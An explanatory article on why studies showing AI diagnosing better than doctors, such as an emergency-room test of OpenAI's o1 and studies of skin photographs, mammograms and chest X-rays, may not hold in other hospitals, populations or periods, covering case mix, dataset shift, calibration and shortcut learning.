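# Why AI accuracy measured against humans may not hold in new settings or later periods

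## What a claim that AI beats humans measures

To compare artificial intelligence (AI) with people, researchers give the same cases to a computer system and to human experts, and count how often each is right. Such comparisons in medicine go back to the 1950s, and they now exist for court decisions, driving, storm forecasts and predictions of world events. Each study measures one system against one group of people, on one set of cases, in one period, but its readers usually want to know whether the AI would also do better in their own hospital, or next year. Sometimes the AI's lead holds or grows, and sometimes it disappears or reverses. Judging which is likely requires knowing what the original study measured.

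### Seventy-six emergency patients

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared physicians with OpenAI's large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and produce text, in six experiments. Five used written-up cases from journals, teaching material and earlier research. The headlines came from the sixth, which used the records of 76 patients from the emergency room of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

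Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) report in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, an earlier version of the study, that they drew 80 patients at random from a two-week period. The hospital had later admitted all of them to general medicine or medical intensive care. The final analysis kept 76. For each patient, the researchers took the text that staff had entered at triage (where a nurse decides how soon someone needs to see a physician), after the emergency physician's examination, and on admission to a ward. The triage text contained little beyond age, sex, main complaint, the nurse's note and vital signs.

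A model called o1 and two attending physicians (doctors who have finished their training) in internal medicine read this text, and each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other internists read the whole record, including follow-up visits, and determined what the patient had. They then graded each list from 0 to 5 without knowing who or what had written it. A list scored 5 if it contained the exact diagnosis and 4 if it contained something very close, and either score counted as a success.

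| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (51 cases) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| After the emergency physician's examination | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

The model led at every stage, and its lead was statistically significant at the first two. Brodeur and colleagues describe the gap as widest at triage, where information is scarcest. That is true against Physician 1, but only by one case, with a lead of nine cases at triage and eight at the next stage. Against Physician 2, the lead grew from thirteen cases at triage to fifteen after the examination. At admission, the two physicians differed from each other by seven cases, while the model beat the better one by two. The model's measured lead therefore depends a good deal on which doctors a study recruits.

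### The parts of the claim

Any claim that an AI beats humans has six parts: the cases, the reference standard (whatever counts as the right answer), the people the AI is compared with, the version of the AI, the metric and the period. Changing any of them produces a different claim, which may or may not be true.

The Boston sample contains only patients who turned out to be ill enough to stay, which triage staff can't know in advance. It excludes people who went home that evening and those who went to surgical wards. The model's accuracy for everyone who walks into an emergency room could therefore be higher or lower than 67.1%. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield made the related criticism that the paper doesn't analyse the patients for whom the model fails. These patients might be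 disproportionately old, or not speak English, or have unusual symptoms. He is right that this analysis is missing, though a sample of 76 patients is too small for it to show much.

The choice of human comparison group caused the most public trouble. WRVO's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), a local station's copy of a story from the US broadcaster NPR, carries a correction because an earlier headline said the AI had beaten emergency doctors, when none had taken the test. In the newsletter post *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (You Can Know Things), Kristen Panthagani, an emergency medicine resident, argues that emergency physicians have far more practice at reasoning from a few lines of text, and that the internists in the study fell significantly behind only at the two stages where emergency physicians normally take the lead. The results fit her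 argument, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that everyone's performance converges as the patient record fills up. Because the study included no emergency physicians, its data cannot distinguish between the two.

A comparator also includes the information, tools and time that people had. In Boston the physicians, like the model, worked from text alone. This made the comparison even, but doctors can normally also see and question the patient. Reports in other fields often omit these conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on tests for AI systems that process images as well as text. Of these, 49 give a human baseline, and just one states a time limit for the people who took the test. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, developers should disclose any differences between the AI's test and the humans'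 test.

The reference standard in Boston was expert opinion with the benefit of hindsight. The grading was less precise than a percentage with a decimal point suggests, because the two graders gave the same score to only 54% of the lists before discussing their disagreements. The blinding worked, though. When the graders had to guess whether a list came from a person or a machine, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%, so favouritism seems unlikely to explain the model's lead.

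The choice of metric can matter more than any of this. In another of the six experiments, o1-preview, an earlier version of the model, worked through 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the same answers produced three different scores. Its first suggestion was correct in 52% of cases, its list included the correct diagnosis in 78.3%, and its list included a suggestion that was correct, very close or merely helpful in 97.9%.

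Panthagani's deeper objection is also to the metric. An emergency physician asked to list five diagnoses for a patient with chest pain lists the conditions that could kill the patient, even when heartburn is more likely, and loses points for it under the Boston rule. She would rather know how often the AI misses a deadly diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues measured something close to this on 18 teaching cases, using only triage information. The median share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses that o1-preview listed was 92%, not significantly higher than the share for attending physicians or residents. So few cases could easily hide a real difference, but the study shows no AI advantage on this metric.

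The result also applies to a particular model version and period. The study tested o1 on the emergency patients' cases and o1-preview in most of the other experiments. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World E.R. Patients* mistakenly credits the preview version with the hospital result. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and by the time the paper appeared, its co-author Thomas Buckley was calling that "ancient history". A hospital that buys a system now will be buying a different and quite possibly better one.

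Headlines tend to report only the winner and the score. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports 67% for the model against 55% "for physicians". The 55% is the score of the better of two physicians at one of three stages.

### What the authors concluded

The researchers themselves grew more careful between versions. The earlier one put "superhuman" in its title and found superhuman performance in every experiment. The word is gone from the *Science* paper, which concludes instead that language models have "eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning" and that prospective trials are urgent. (Language researchers had been through this already: *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found such claims about language benchmarks inadequately grounded.)

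Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency-room experiment a proof of concept. They point out that emergency decisions are mostly about urgency, immediate treatment and where to send the patient, rather than the final diagnosis. They tested only text, and they warn that performance may vary with the diagnosis, the patients and the place of practice. They expect newer models to do as well or better. None of them sees the result as a reason to replace doctors. Co-author Adam Rodman told NPR that the model would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

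Interviewed by Narang (2026) in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, Rodman says the study shows that diagnostic performance holds with real clinical data and is not an artefact of tidy cases that clinicians have cleaned up for teaching. Critics of medical AI had long suspected that language models did well only on such cases. The model kept its lead when tested on hospital records instead of written-up cases. This result does not extend to conversations with patients, which are examined separately in studies with simulated patients. Rodman adds that it also does not mean that installing the model would improve anyone's care.

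### Two accuracies and two settings

The source setting is the population, place and period in which researchers measured accuracy. The target setting is the population, place or later period to which someone wants to apply the result. In the Boston study, the source setting is two weeks of medical admissions at one academic hospital. A target setting might be every arrival at a rural hospital three years later.

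Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London told the Science Media Centre that good results on Boston cases are weak evidence of how a model would do with a 78-year-old with a head injury in a London emergency department. He has a stake in the matter because he leads a project to build a European alternative to the American models, but his warning is reasonable. It does not establish that the model would lose its lead in London, though, because the Boston data cannot show whether it would.

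What has to survive the move is a difference:

AI advantage = accuracy of the AI − accuracy of the human comparator, on the same cases

It is negative when the humans do better. Since it has two terms, it can change because either one changes:

change in AI advantage = change in the AI's accuracy − change in the humans' accuracy

Suppose an AI scores 90% and a group of doctors 80% in the source setting, an advantage of 10 points for the AI. If the AI drops to 78% in the target setting and the doctors stay at 80%, the advantage becomes −2. If both lose 12 points, the advantage remains 10, even though the AI has become much less accurate. If the AI stays at 90% and the doctors improve to 92%, the advantage is also −2.

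In the Boston table, the AI's advantage over Physician 1 shrank from about 12 points at triage to under 3 at admission, even though the AI improved. The model's accuracy rose from 67.1% to 81.6%, while the physician's rose from 55.3% to 78.9%. Most research on whether AI systems transfer tracks only AI accuracy. Human accuracy changes for separate reasons, including training, workload and the use of AI itself.

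### Measures for yes-or-no questions

The Boston physicians answered the open question of what was wrong with a patient. Many medical AI systems answer a narrower question, such as whether a patient has sepsis or a scan shows cancer, and accuracy is a poor measure of how well they do it. If 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, a system that flags 80 of them and 90 of the 900 healthy people is right about 890 patients, an accuracy of 89%. A system that never flags anyone is right about 900, or 90%. *Machine learning for predicting emergency department visits*, a study of patients with type 2 diabetes, warns for this reason that accuracy can mislead when one outcome is much rarer than the other.

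Researchers therefore report results for the two groups separately. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease that the system flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease that it does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here 80 of 170, or 47%.

Most systems produce a risk score and raise an alert when it exceeds a chosen value, called the decision threshold. If the hospital lowers the threshold from a predicted risk of 20% to 10%, the same system might catch 92 of the 100 sick patients, raising sensitivity to 92%, and wrongly flag 200 of the healthy ones, lowering specificity to 78%. A doctor who answers yes or no has only one sensitivity and one specificity, so a comparison with an AI depends partly on where its developers set the threshold.

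To avoid choosing a cutoff score, many studies report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. With an AUROC of 0.80, the true case has the higher score in 80% of such pairs. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so halving every predicted risk leaves it unchanged. It does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% should turn out to have the disease. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, two British models for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. In a test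 on 2 million patients, they had nearly the same AUROC, 0.771 and 0.776, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At a threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while NICE Framingham would select 206, almost twice as many, despite its slightly better AUROC.

A model's average predicted risk almost automatically matches the actual rate in the population that supplied its training data. Calibration needs particular attention when the model is used in a different population, because the mismatch appears there and AUROC does not measure it.

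### Three kinds of dataset shift

Dataset shift is the statistical term for any difference between data from the source setting and data from the target setting. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) sorts these differences into three basic kinds. Here, X stands for a model's inputs (age, symptoms, laboratory values, images) and Y for the outcome it predicts.

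In a covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes. The standard example is a model developed on adults and then used on children. Even if the link between symptoms and disease were the same at every age, the model would be extrapolating to patients unlike those in its training data. A physician who had only treated adults would struggle too, so this kind of shift can lower the accuracy of both the AI and the physician and leave the AI's advantage roughly unchanged.

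A prevalence shift, also called label shift or prior probability shift, is a change in the share of patients who have the condition, P(Y). Wan and colleagues cite a rule for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. Researchers developed the rule on patients in specialist care, where clots are more common than in general practice, and it had lower sensitivity and specificity among general practitioners' patients.

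In a concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X), changes. For example, a model might predict the course of Covid-19 from patients' symptoms and scans on admission to hospital. As vaccines spread and new variants replaced old ones, the same symptoms and scans came to indicate a different risk.

*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) defines each shift more strictly, as a change in one thing while everything else stays the same. In a pure prevalence shift, the disease becomes more or less common, but patients with it present the same way as before, and so do patients without it. Sensitivity and specificity at a given threshold should then not change. In the thrombosis example both fell, so prevalence cannot have been the only difference; presumably the general practitioners also saw milder or earlier clots. Butler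 and colleagues say that shifts in healthcare are usually combined like this.

How a hospital can fix a failing model depends on this distinction. If only prevalence has changed, the hospital can correct the predicted risks by adding a constant to the model's formula. If the relation between inputs and outcome has changed, it needs to re-estimate the formula on local data. Sometimes the natural remedy is to correct the measurements instead, as in Butler and colleagues' imagined example of a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitors there record vital signs differently.

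It is hard to tell from summary figures why a model performs differently in a new setting. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicts the risk of blocked coronary arteries. Its developers used data from 18 European and American centres, where 31% of patients had the condition, and other researchers tested it in Innsbruck, where 44% did. If higher prevalence had been the only difference, the predicted risks should have been too low, but they were too high and too extreme. Re-estimating the model on the Innsbruck patients improved its calibration without anyone needing to find out how those patients differed.

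## How a different mix of cases can reverse the result

An AI that is more accurate than doctors at one hospital can lose that lead at another, even if the AI and the doctors handle every kind of case as well as before. This can happen if the new hospital sees more of the cases at which the doctors are better.

### Separating case mix from everything else

Sort the cases into types, labelled k, which might be diseases, age groups or degrees of difficulty. Let sₖ be the share of type k in the source setting, tₖ its share in the target setting, and dₖ the AI advantage within that type. The overall advantage is the average of the advantages within types, weighted by their shares (Σ means "add up over all types"):

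advantage in the source = Σ sₖ · dₖ(source)

advantage in the target = Σ tₖ · dₖ(target)

The change is the second line minus the first. To separate its causes, add and subtract Σ tₖ · dₖ(source), the advantage the AI would have with the target's cases and the source's performance. Regrouping the terms gives:

change in AI advantage = Σ (tₖ − sₖ) · dₖ(source) + Σ tₖ · (dₖ(target) − dₖ(source))

The first sum is the effect of case mix, and the second is the effect of changes within each type of case. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this kind of decomposition in 1955, and economists later used it to study wage gaps. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) applies it to the average error of a single AI model.

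Suppose an AI gets 94% of type A cases right and 70% of type B, while humans get 90% and 82%. The AI leads by 4 points on type A and trails by 12 on type B.

| Share of type A | AI | Humans | AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91.6% | 89.2% | +2.4 |
| 75% | 88.0% | 88.0% | 0 |
| 60% | 84.4% | 86.8% | −2.4 |

Accuracy on each type is the same in both rows, for the AI and for the humans, so the second sum is zero. When type A falls from 90% to 60% of cases, the first sum is (0.6 − 0.9) × 4 + (0.4 − 0.1) × (−12) = −4.8 points, which is the whole change from +2.4 to −2.4.

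Under this formula, a change of mix alone cannot put the AI behind if it leads on every type, because an average of positive numbers is positive. The mix can change the size of the lead only if the lead differs between types, which happens when AI accuracy and human accuracy vary by different amounts from one type to another.

When mix and performance change together, the share of the total change attributed to each depends partly on the method of calculation. Suppose that in the 60% setting the AI also gets 76% of type B cases right, instead of 70%. The formula attributes −4.8 points to case mix and +2.4 to the improvement. An equally valid method applies the change of mix to the new advantages and the improvement to the old mix, which gives −3.0 and +0.6. Both methods give a total of −2.4 points.

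### A reversal in skin photographs

Something close to the worked example happened to a Google model that suggests diagnoses from skin photographs and answers about medical history. *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on cases new to it, from 22 clinics around San Francisco, and compared it with the Stanford dermatologists who had assessed the same cases. An answer counted as correct if its top three diagnoses included the one that a panel of three dermatologists had ranked first. Clinicians had taken the photographs in some cases and patients in others. The researchers then resampled 500 cases of each kind so that the mix of diseases matched the data Google had used to develop the model.

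| Photographs taken by | Mix of diseases | AI | Dermatologists | AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Stanford's own | 73.6% | 78.7% | −5.1 |
| Clinicians | As in the AI's development data | 83.6% | 77.3% | +6.3 |
| Patients | Stanford's own | 70.7% | 87.3% | −16.6 |
| Patients | As in the AI's development data | 79.1% | 88.9% | −9.8 |

The development data had more acne, eczema, psoriasis and moles, while the Stanford cases had more infections, such as ringworm and shingles. On the clinicians' photographs, the dermatologists were more accurate than the AI with Stanford's mix of cases but less accurate than it with the development mix. The dermatologists' accuracy hardly changed between the two mixes, so nearly all of the difference came from the change in the AI's accuracy. A regression analysis of the errors supports this, since several disease categories were associated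 with the AI's accuracy and none with the dermatologists'.

The AI's lead after resampling could still be due to chance, because the two 95% confidence intervals overlap (78.7% to 87.8% for the AI, 71.1% to 82.7% for the dermatologists). The scoring rule also affects which side leads. When the model was allowed to list up to seven diagnoses for cases where its confidence was low, it was ahead on the clinicians' photographs before any resampling, by 84.6% to 80.5%.

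Case mix was clearly a substantial cause of the AI's lower score at Stanford, but it may not have been the only one. The model scored 82.6% on held-out cases from its development data, 9 points higher than on the clinicians' photographs at Stanford. When Rikhye and colleagues adjusted the Stanford cases to match the development mix, the model's score rose by 10 points, enough to explain the whole gap. When they adjusted the development cases to match Stanford's mix, the score fell by only 3.7 points, to 78.9%. The two estimates differ partly because the effect attributed to case mix depends on which set is adjusted, and partly because of sampling error.

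### Rare diseases and enriched test sets

Patients with a disease and patients without it are also two case types, with sensitivity as the accuracy on the first and specificity as the accuracy on the second. Overall, then:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

Take an AI with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, and doctors with 80% and 92%. If half of the patients in a test set are ill, the AI wins by 87.5% to 86%. If 1% of them are ill, it loses by 85.1% to 91.9%. (A hospital might want the AI anyway, since accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad.)

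Prevalence has an even larger effect on the positive predictive value. By Bayes' rule:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 10,000 people take it. At a prevalence of 50%, it flags 4,500 of the 5,000 people who are ill and 250 of the 5,000 who are not, so 4,500 of the 4,750 people flagged are ill, or about 95%. At a prevalence of 1%, it flags 90 of the 100 who are ill and 495 of the 9,900 who are not. Only 90 of the 585 people flagged are then ill, or about 15%, even though the test's sensitivity and specificity are the same.

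Researchers enrich test sets with disease because a random sample would have to be very large to include enough cases. In a Korean screening study discussed below, about one woman in 630 had breast cancer, so a random sample would need about 63,000 mammograms to include 100 cancers. If enrichment changed only the prevalence, readers could correct for it with the formulas above. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a primer on these measures, advises readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as "inherently stable", and mentions only in passing that population factors may make them vary.

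A test's sensitivity and specificity often vary with the mix of cases. *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (Ransohoff and Feinstein, 1978) gives this as one reason why so many tests proved worthless after early promise: researchers had tried them on too narrow a range of patients. For example, a cancer test might be tried only on people with large tumours and on healthy volunteers. That set leaves out small tumours, which would lower the sensitivity, and harmless lumps, which would lower the specificity. If an AI and humans are compared on such a set, the result favours whichever side would have had more trouble with the missing cases.

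This kind of variation between groups of patients is called the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, write that a test's sensitivity typically falls and its specificity rises when it moves to a population where the disease is rarer. In the thrombosis example of the previous section, however, both fell.

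Some spectrum effects are harmless. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity). For the test above, the ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into 18 to 99, or the same 15%. If sensitivity and specificity shift but the ratio stays the same, a positive result means what it did before. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, reserve the term "spectrum bias" for shifts that change the ratio. Among 1,781 women who had cervical smears, age affected the smear's sensitivity or specificity without causing a spectrum bias.

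A meta-analysis by Yoon and colleagues (2023) suggests that test sets enriched with cancers have made AI look better than it is at reading mammograms. *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* (Kwon, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI working alone had a significantly higher AUROC than radiologists in six studies that used such sets, but not in seven that used the records of ordinary screening. The AUROC does not depend on prevalence, so the number of extra cancers cannot by itself explain the difference. The choice of cases may explain it, and so may the way radiologists read when cancers are unusually common.

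### Dense breasts

Dense breast tissue can hide tumours on a mammogram, so density is a natural way to group cases. Marthe Larsen of the Norwegian Institute of Public Health and colleagues ran a commercial AI system, Transpara 2.1, on 200,000 examinations from Norway's national screening programme. The system's AUROC was 0.955 in the least dense breasts and 0.857 in the densest, according to DenseBreast-info's *Reduced AI Performance in Dense Breasts*.

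The fall came mainly from interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next one. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture* reports that the AUROC did not differ significantly by density when Larsen and colleagues counted only the cancers that screening had found. The rate of interval cancers rose from 0.5 per 1,000 examinations in the least dense group to 3.1 in the densest. Interval cancers lower an AI's score in general. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one version of Transpara had an AUROC of 0.976 for 737 screen-detected cancers and 0.928 once the researchers added 200 interval cancers.

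The screening radiologists did not catch any of the interval cancers either, so their accuracy almost certainly fell with density too. In *Assessing the Effect of Breast Density on Screening Performance*, Mistry, Walton and colleagues (2026) followed 564,681 women in New South Wales, Australia, where radiologists read the images. Interval cancers made up 10.9% of all cancers in the least dense breasts and 46.6% in the densest. Among women in their fifties who had been screened before, sensitivity fell with density from 93.7% to 52.9%.

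To show how a different mix of cases changes the AI's advantage, a study must test the AI and radiologists on the same images. Kwon and colleagues ran an AI system from the company Lunit on the first mammograms of 89,855 Korean women and compared its readings with the radiologists' original ones.

| Breast density | Cancers | Sensitivity: AI | Sensitivity: radiologists | Specificity: AI | Specificity: radiologists |
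|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not dense | 18 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 96.1% | 86.5% |
| Heterogeneously dense | 66 | 63.6% | 75.8% | 93.6% | 77.9% |
| Extremely dense | 59 | 67.8% | 61.0% | 91.5% | 74.5% |

Between the top and bottom rows, the AI's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.80 and the radiologists' from 0.82 to 0.68. The AI became less accurate, but its lead over the radiologists more than doubled. These AUROCs are the average of sensitivity and specificity, as they are whenever a reader answers only yes or no, so they aren't comparable with the Norwegian ones. The AI's higher specificity is well supported in every group. The differences in sensitivity are based on few cancers, and none is statistically significant. Several authors work for Lunit.

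The Danish study *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* divides cancers differently, into those detected at screening and interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. It applied an AI to 249,402 screenings, with the threshold set so that the AI's sensitivity matched that of the first radiologist to read each image. The AI caught 1,292 of 2,033 cancers and the radiologists 1,291, but they were often different cancers. The AI caught 1,166 of the screen-detected cancers and the radiologists 1,252, while the AI caught 126 of the interval cancers and the radiologists 39. The AI therefore trailed by about 6 percentage points on screen-detected cancers and led by about 16 on interval cancers. These differences cancelled out because 27% of the cancers were interval cancers. If the same differences held elsewhere, the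 AI would trail by about 3 points where interval cancers make up 11% of the total, as among Australian women with the least dense breasts, and lead by about 4 where they make up 47%, as among those with the densest. A limitation of this calculation is that whether a cancer counts as screen-detected depends on what the radiologists saw.

Researchers at Duke University in North Carolina tested an AI working alone on 4,855 screening examinations of women who did not have cancer. Healthcare in Europe's *Breast cancer AI* reports that false alarms were more likely for Black women than for white women, and for women in their seventies than for those in their fifties. This is useful to a hospital choosing a product, but without the radiologists' false alarms for the same women, we can't tell where the AI's advantage over radiologists is larger or smaller.

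### Skin tone

Most of the images used to train AI for skin disease show light skin, and researchers have long suspected that the systems do worse on dark skin. In 2022, Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues published Diverse Dermatology Images, a set of 656 photographs with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses and comparable numbers of patients with light, medium and dark skin. The set has become a common test for such disparities.

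*Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) examined whether skin tone is the main problem, since patients with darker skin in poorer regions also tend to have different diseases from those in the training images. The study tested four image models, including one trained on skin cancers. When the diseases were broadly matched, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies in each category) differed by 0.10 to 0.18 between the best and worst skin-tone groups. When the cancer model was given mostly rashes and infections instead of tumours, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.21, not far above guessing.

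The difference in size is convincing, though the two numbers come from different tasks. The skin-tone gap may be overstated, because it is the best group's result minus the worst group's, which can never be negative, and with only 55 to 77 test images per group, chance alone could produce a gap. The gap also had no consistent direction, since the cancer model did worst on the lightest skin and a general-purpose model did worst on the darkest.

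However, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, found that AI tended to be more accurate on lighter skin. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, four AI apps performed poorly on all skin tones, giving the right diagnosis for 25.0% of images of the lightest skin, 22.1% of the middle group and 18.4% of the darkest.

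Doctors also diagnose skin disease less accurately on dark skin. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) showed 364 images of 46 diseases to dermatologists and primary-care physicians in 39 countries. Dermatologists included the correct disease among their three suggestions 38% of the time and primary-care physicians 19%. Physicians as a whole were about 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin. The researchers had also built an AI that was almost equally accurate for all skin tones, and an AI like that would have a larger advantage over doctors on dark skin. However, the experiment doesn't measure that advantage fairly, because the AI chose among nine categories while the doctors could name any disease.

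People are not always less accurate at diagnosing disease on darker skin. Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, reviewed 16 studies of physicians and medical students. Accuracy was lower on darker skin in 11 of them, higher in 3 and not significantly different in 2. For some diseases, including tinea capitis, a scalp infection, several studies found higher accuracy on darker skin, perhaps because the disease is more common or more visible in patients with dark skin. Ding and colleagues rate the certainty of these findings as very low, and none of the studies took place where most patients have dark skin.

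AI and doctors both tend to be less accurate on dark skin, but nobody has established which loses more accuracy. Rikhye and colleagues came closest. They compared an AI with dermatologists on the same patients and found no association between skin type and the errors of either. But only 63 of the patients were recorded as having one of the two darkest skin types, too few to rule out a gap as large as the one Groh and colleagues found.

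### What reweighting can repair

If only the case mix differs, a hospital can estimate the AI's advantage among its own patients without testing the AI again. It counts its cases of each type, then averages the advantages the original study found for each type, weighting each by that type's share of its own cases.

The mammography studies allow a rough estimate of how much the mix of cases matters. In Korea, the AI's overall sensitivity was 67%, 3 points below the radiologists' 70%. About 20% of the Korean cancers were in breasts that Lunit's software rated extremely dense, the only group in which the AI had higher sensitivity than the radiologists. In New South Wales, where Mistry and colleagues rated density with the same software, 3% of cancers were in extremely dense breasts. Reweighting the Korean results to the Australian mix of cancers widens the gap to 7 points, with sensitivity of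 70% for the AI and 77% for the radiologists.

It would be unwise to rely on that 7, which comes from only 143 cancers. Reweighting also magnifies the noise in whichever types were scarce in the original study. In the worked example at the start of this section, a study of 200 cases with 90% type A would include 20 of type B. An accuracy of 70% measured on 20 cases is typically off by about 10 points. In a target setting with 40% type B, that error alone moves the overall result by 4 points, more than the 2.4-point deficit that reweighting is supposed to reveal.

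Reweighting by density cannot account for the difference in specificity between the two studies. The Korean radiologists correctly cleared between 77% and 79% of healthy women in each of the software's density groups, so no mix of densities could raise their overall rate above 79%. The Australian radiologists cleared 90.3% at first screenings and 97.5% at later ones. This difference belongs to the second sum in the formula, the changes within types. The women in the two studies also differed in age (an average of 43.5 in Korea and 61 in Australia), which a division by density alone ignores. Finer types would help, but each would contain fewer cases.

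Reweighting also fails for cases that the source study did not include. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) states that one can compare performance within types only for cases that occur in both settings. For example, a study of skin cancers provides no estimate of AI's advantage on eczema to reweight.

Developers can use the same idea to fix the AI itself, with similar limits. Rikhye and colleagues' skin model began at 72.6% on the clinicians' photographs in their held-out test data. Adjusting its scores to Stanford's mix of diseases raised this to 76.8%, and retraining it on old images resampled to that mix brought it to 78.1%, level with the dermatologists' 77.8%. Larger gains required new images. The researchers added Stanford cases, favouring diseases that were scarce in the original training data, then retrained only the model's last layer and adjusted its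 scores again. This brought it to 85.9%. On the patients' own photographs, the same steps raised it from 69.7% to 84.2%, still slightly below the dermatologists' 86.8%.

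## Scans from other hospitals and machines

Two hospitals can treat the same diseases in the same proportions and still produce different images, because their scanners come from different makers, their technicians position patients differently, and their software sharpens and compresses images differently. These differences mostly don't hinder radiologists, but they may make an image model less accurate. Any such loss belongs to the second sum in the previous section's formula (the changes within each type of case), so reweighting the case mix won't predict it.

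### How a model learns a shortcut

Developers train an image model on thousands of labelled scans, adjusting its internal weights until its outputs match the labels. This procedure doesn't restrict the model to features of the lungs. If scans from one machine show pneumonia more often than scans from another, recognising which machine was used helps to predict the label, so training strengthens the weights that detect the machine. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a feature that predicts the answer in the source data but isn't a sign of the disease.

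Using a shortcut can be statistically sound in the setting where the model was trained. Suppose 34.2% of the X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia and 1.2% of those from another. Before anyone looks at the lungs, the odds of pneumonia are 0.52 at the first hospital and 0.012 at the second, so by Bayes' rule the same shadow on a lung implies odds about 43 times higher at the first. On a mixture of patients from both, a model that recognises the hospital and applies this factor will be more accurate than one that reads only the lungs. The factor doesn't apply at a third hospital, and if the scanners there resemble the first hospital's, the model will overestimate every patient's risk.

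### Three hospital systems

The two percentages are real figures from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from these two hospitals and a third hospital system in Indiana, where 1.0% of images showed pneumonia. They trained a neural network on X-rays from one or both of the first two hospitals, then tested it on new X-rays from the same source and on X-rays from elsewhere. External validation means testing an unchanged model on data from a place that did not supply its training data, and Zech and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had done this for networks reading X-rays. The table gives the AUROCs.

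| Trained on | New X-rays, same source | Mount Sinai | NIH | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | – | – | 0.725 |
| NIH (tested at Mount Sinai) | 0.750 | 0.695 | – | – |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | – | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | – | 0.815 |

In all five comparisons, the network scored lower on X-rays from new hospitals than on X-rays from where it was trained. The drop was statistically significant in three comparisons, when the network was trained on NIH X-rays and tested on Mount Sinai's, when it was trained on Mount Sinai's and tested on NIH's, and when it was trained on both and tested on Indiana's. The other two comparisons, also tested on Indiana X-rays, are inconclusive because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia.

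The model that scored 0.931 on the mixed set scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH when Zech and colleagues tested it on each hospital separately, about the same as the single-hospital models. Its extra success on the mixed set came from telling the hospitals apart. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in that set came from Mount Sinai, against about 20% of the other X-rays. For a randomly chosen pneumonia case and non-case, the chance that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH is 0.92 × 0.80, or about 0.74. In another 25% of pairs, both come from the same hospital, and guessing gets half of those right. A rule that uses only the hospital's name should therefore have an AUROC of about 0.74 + 0.12 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this rule and got 0.861.

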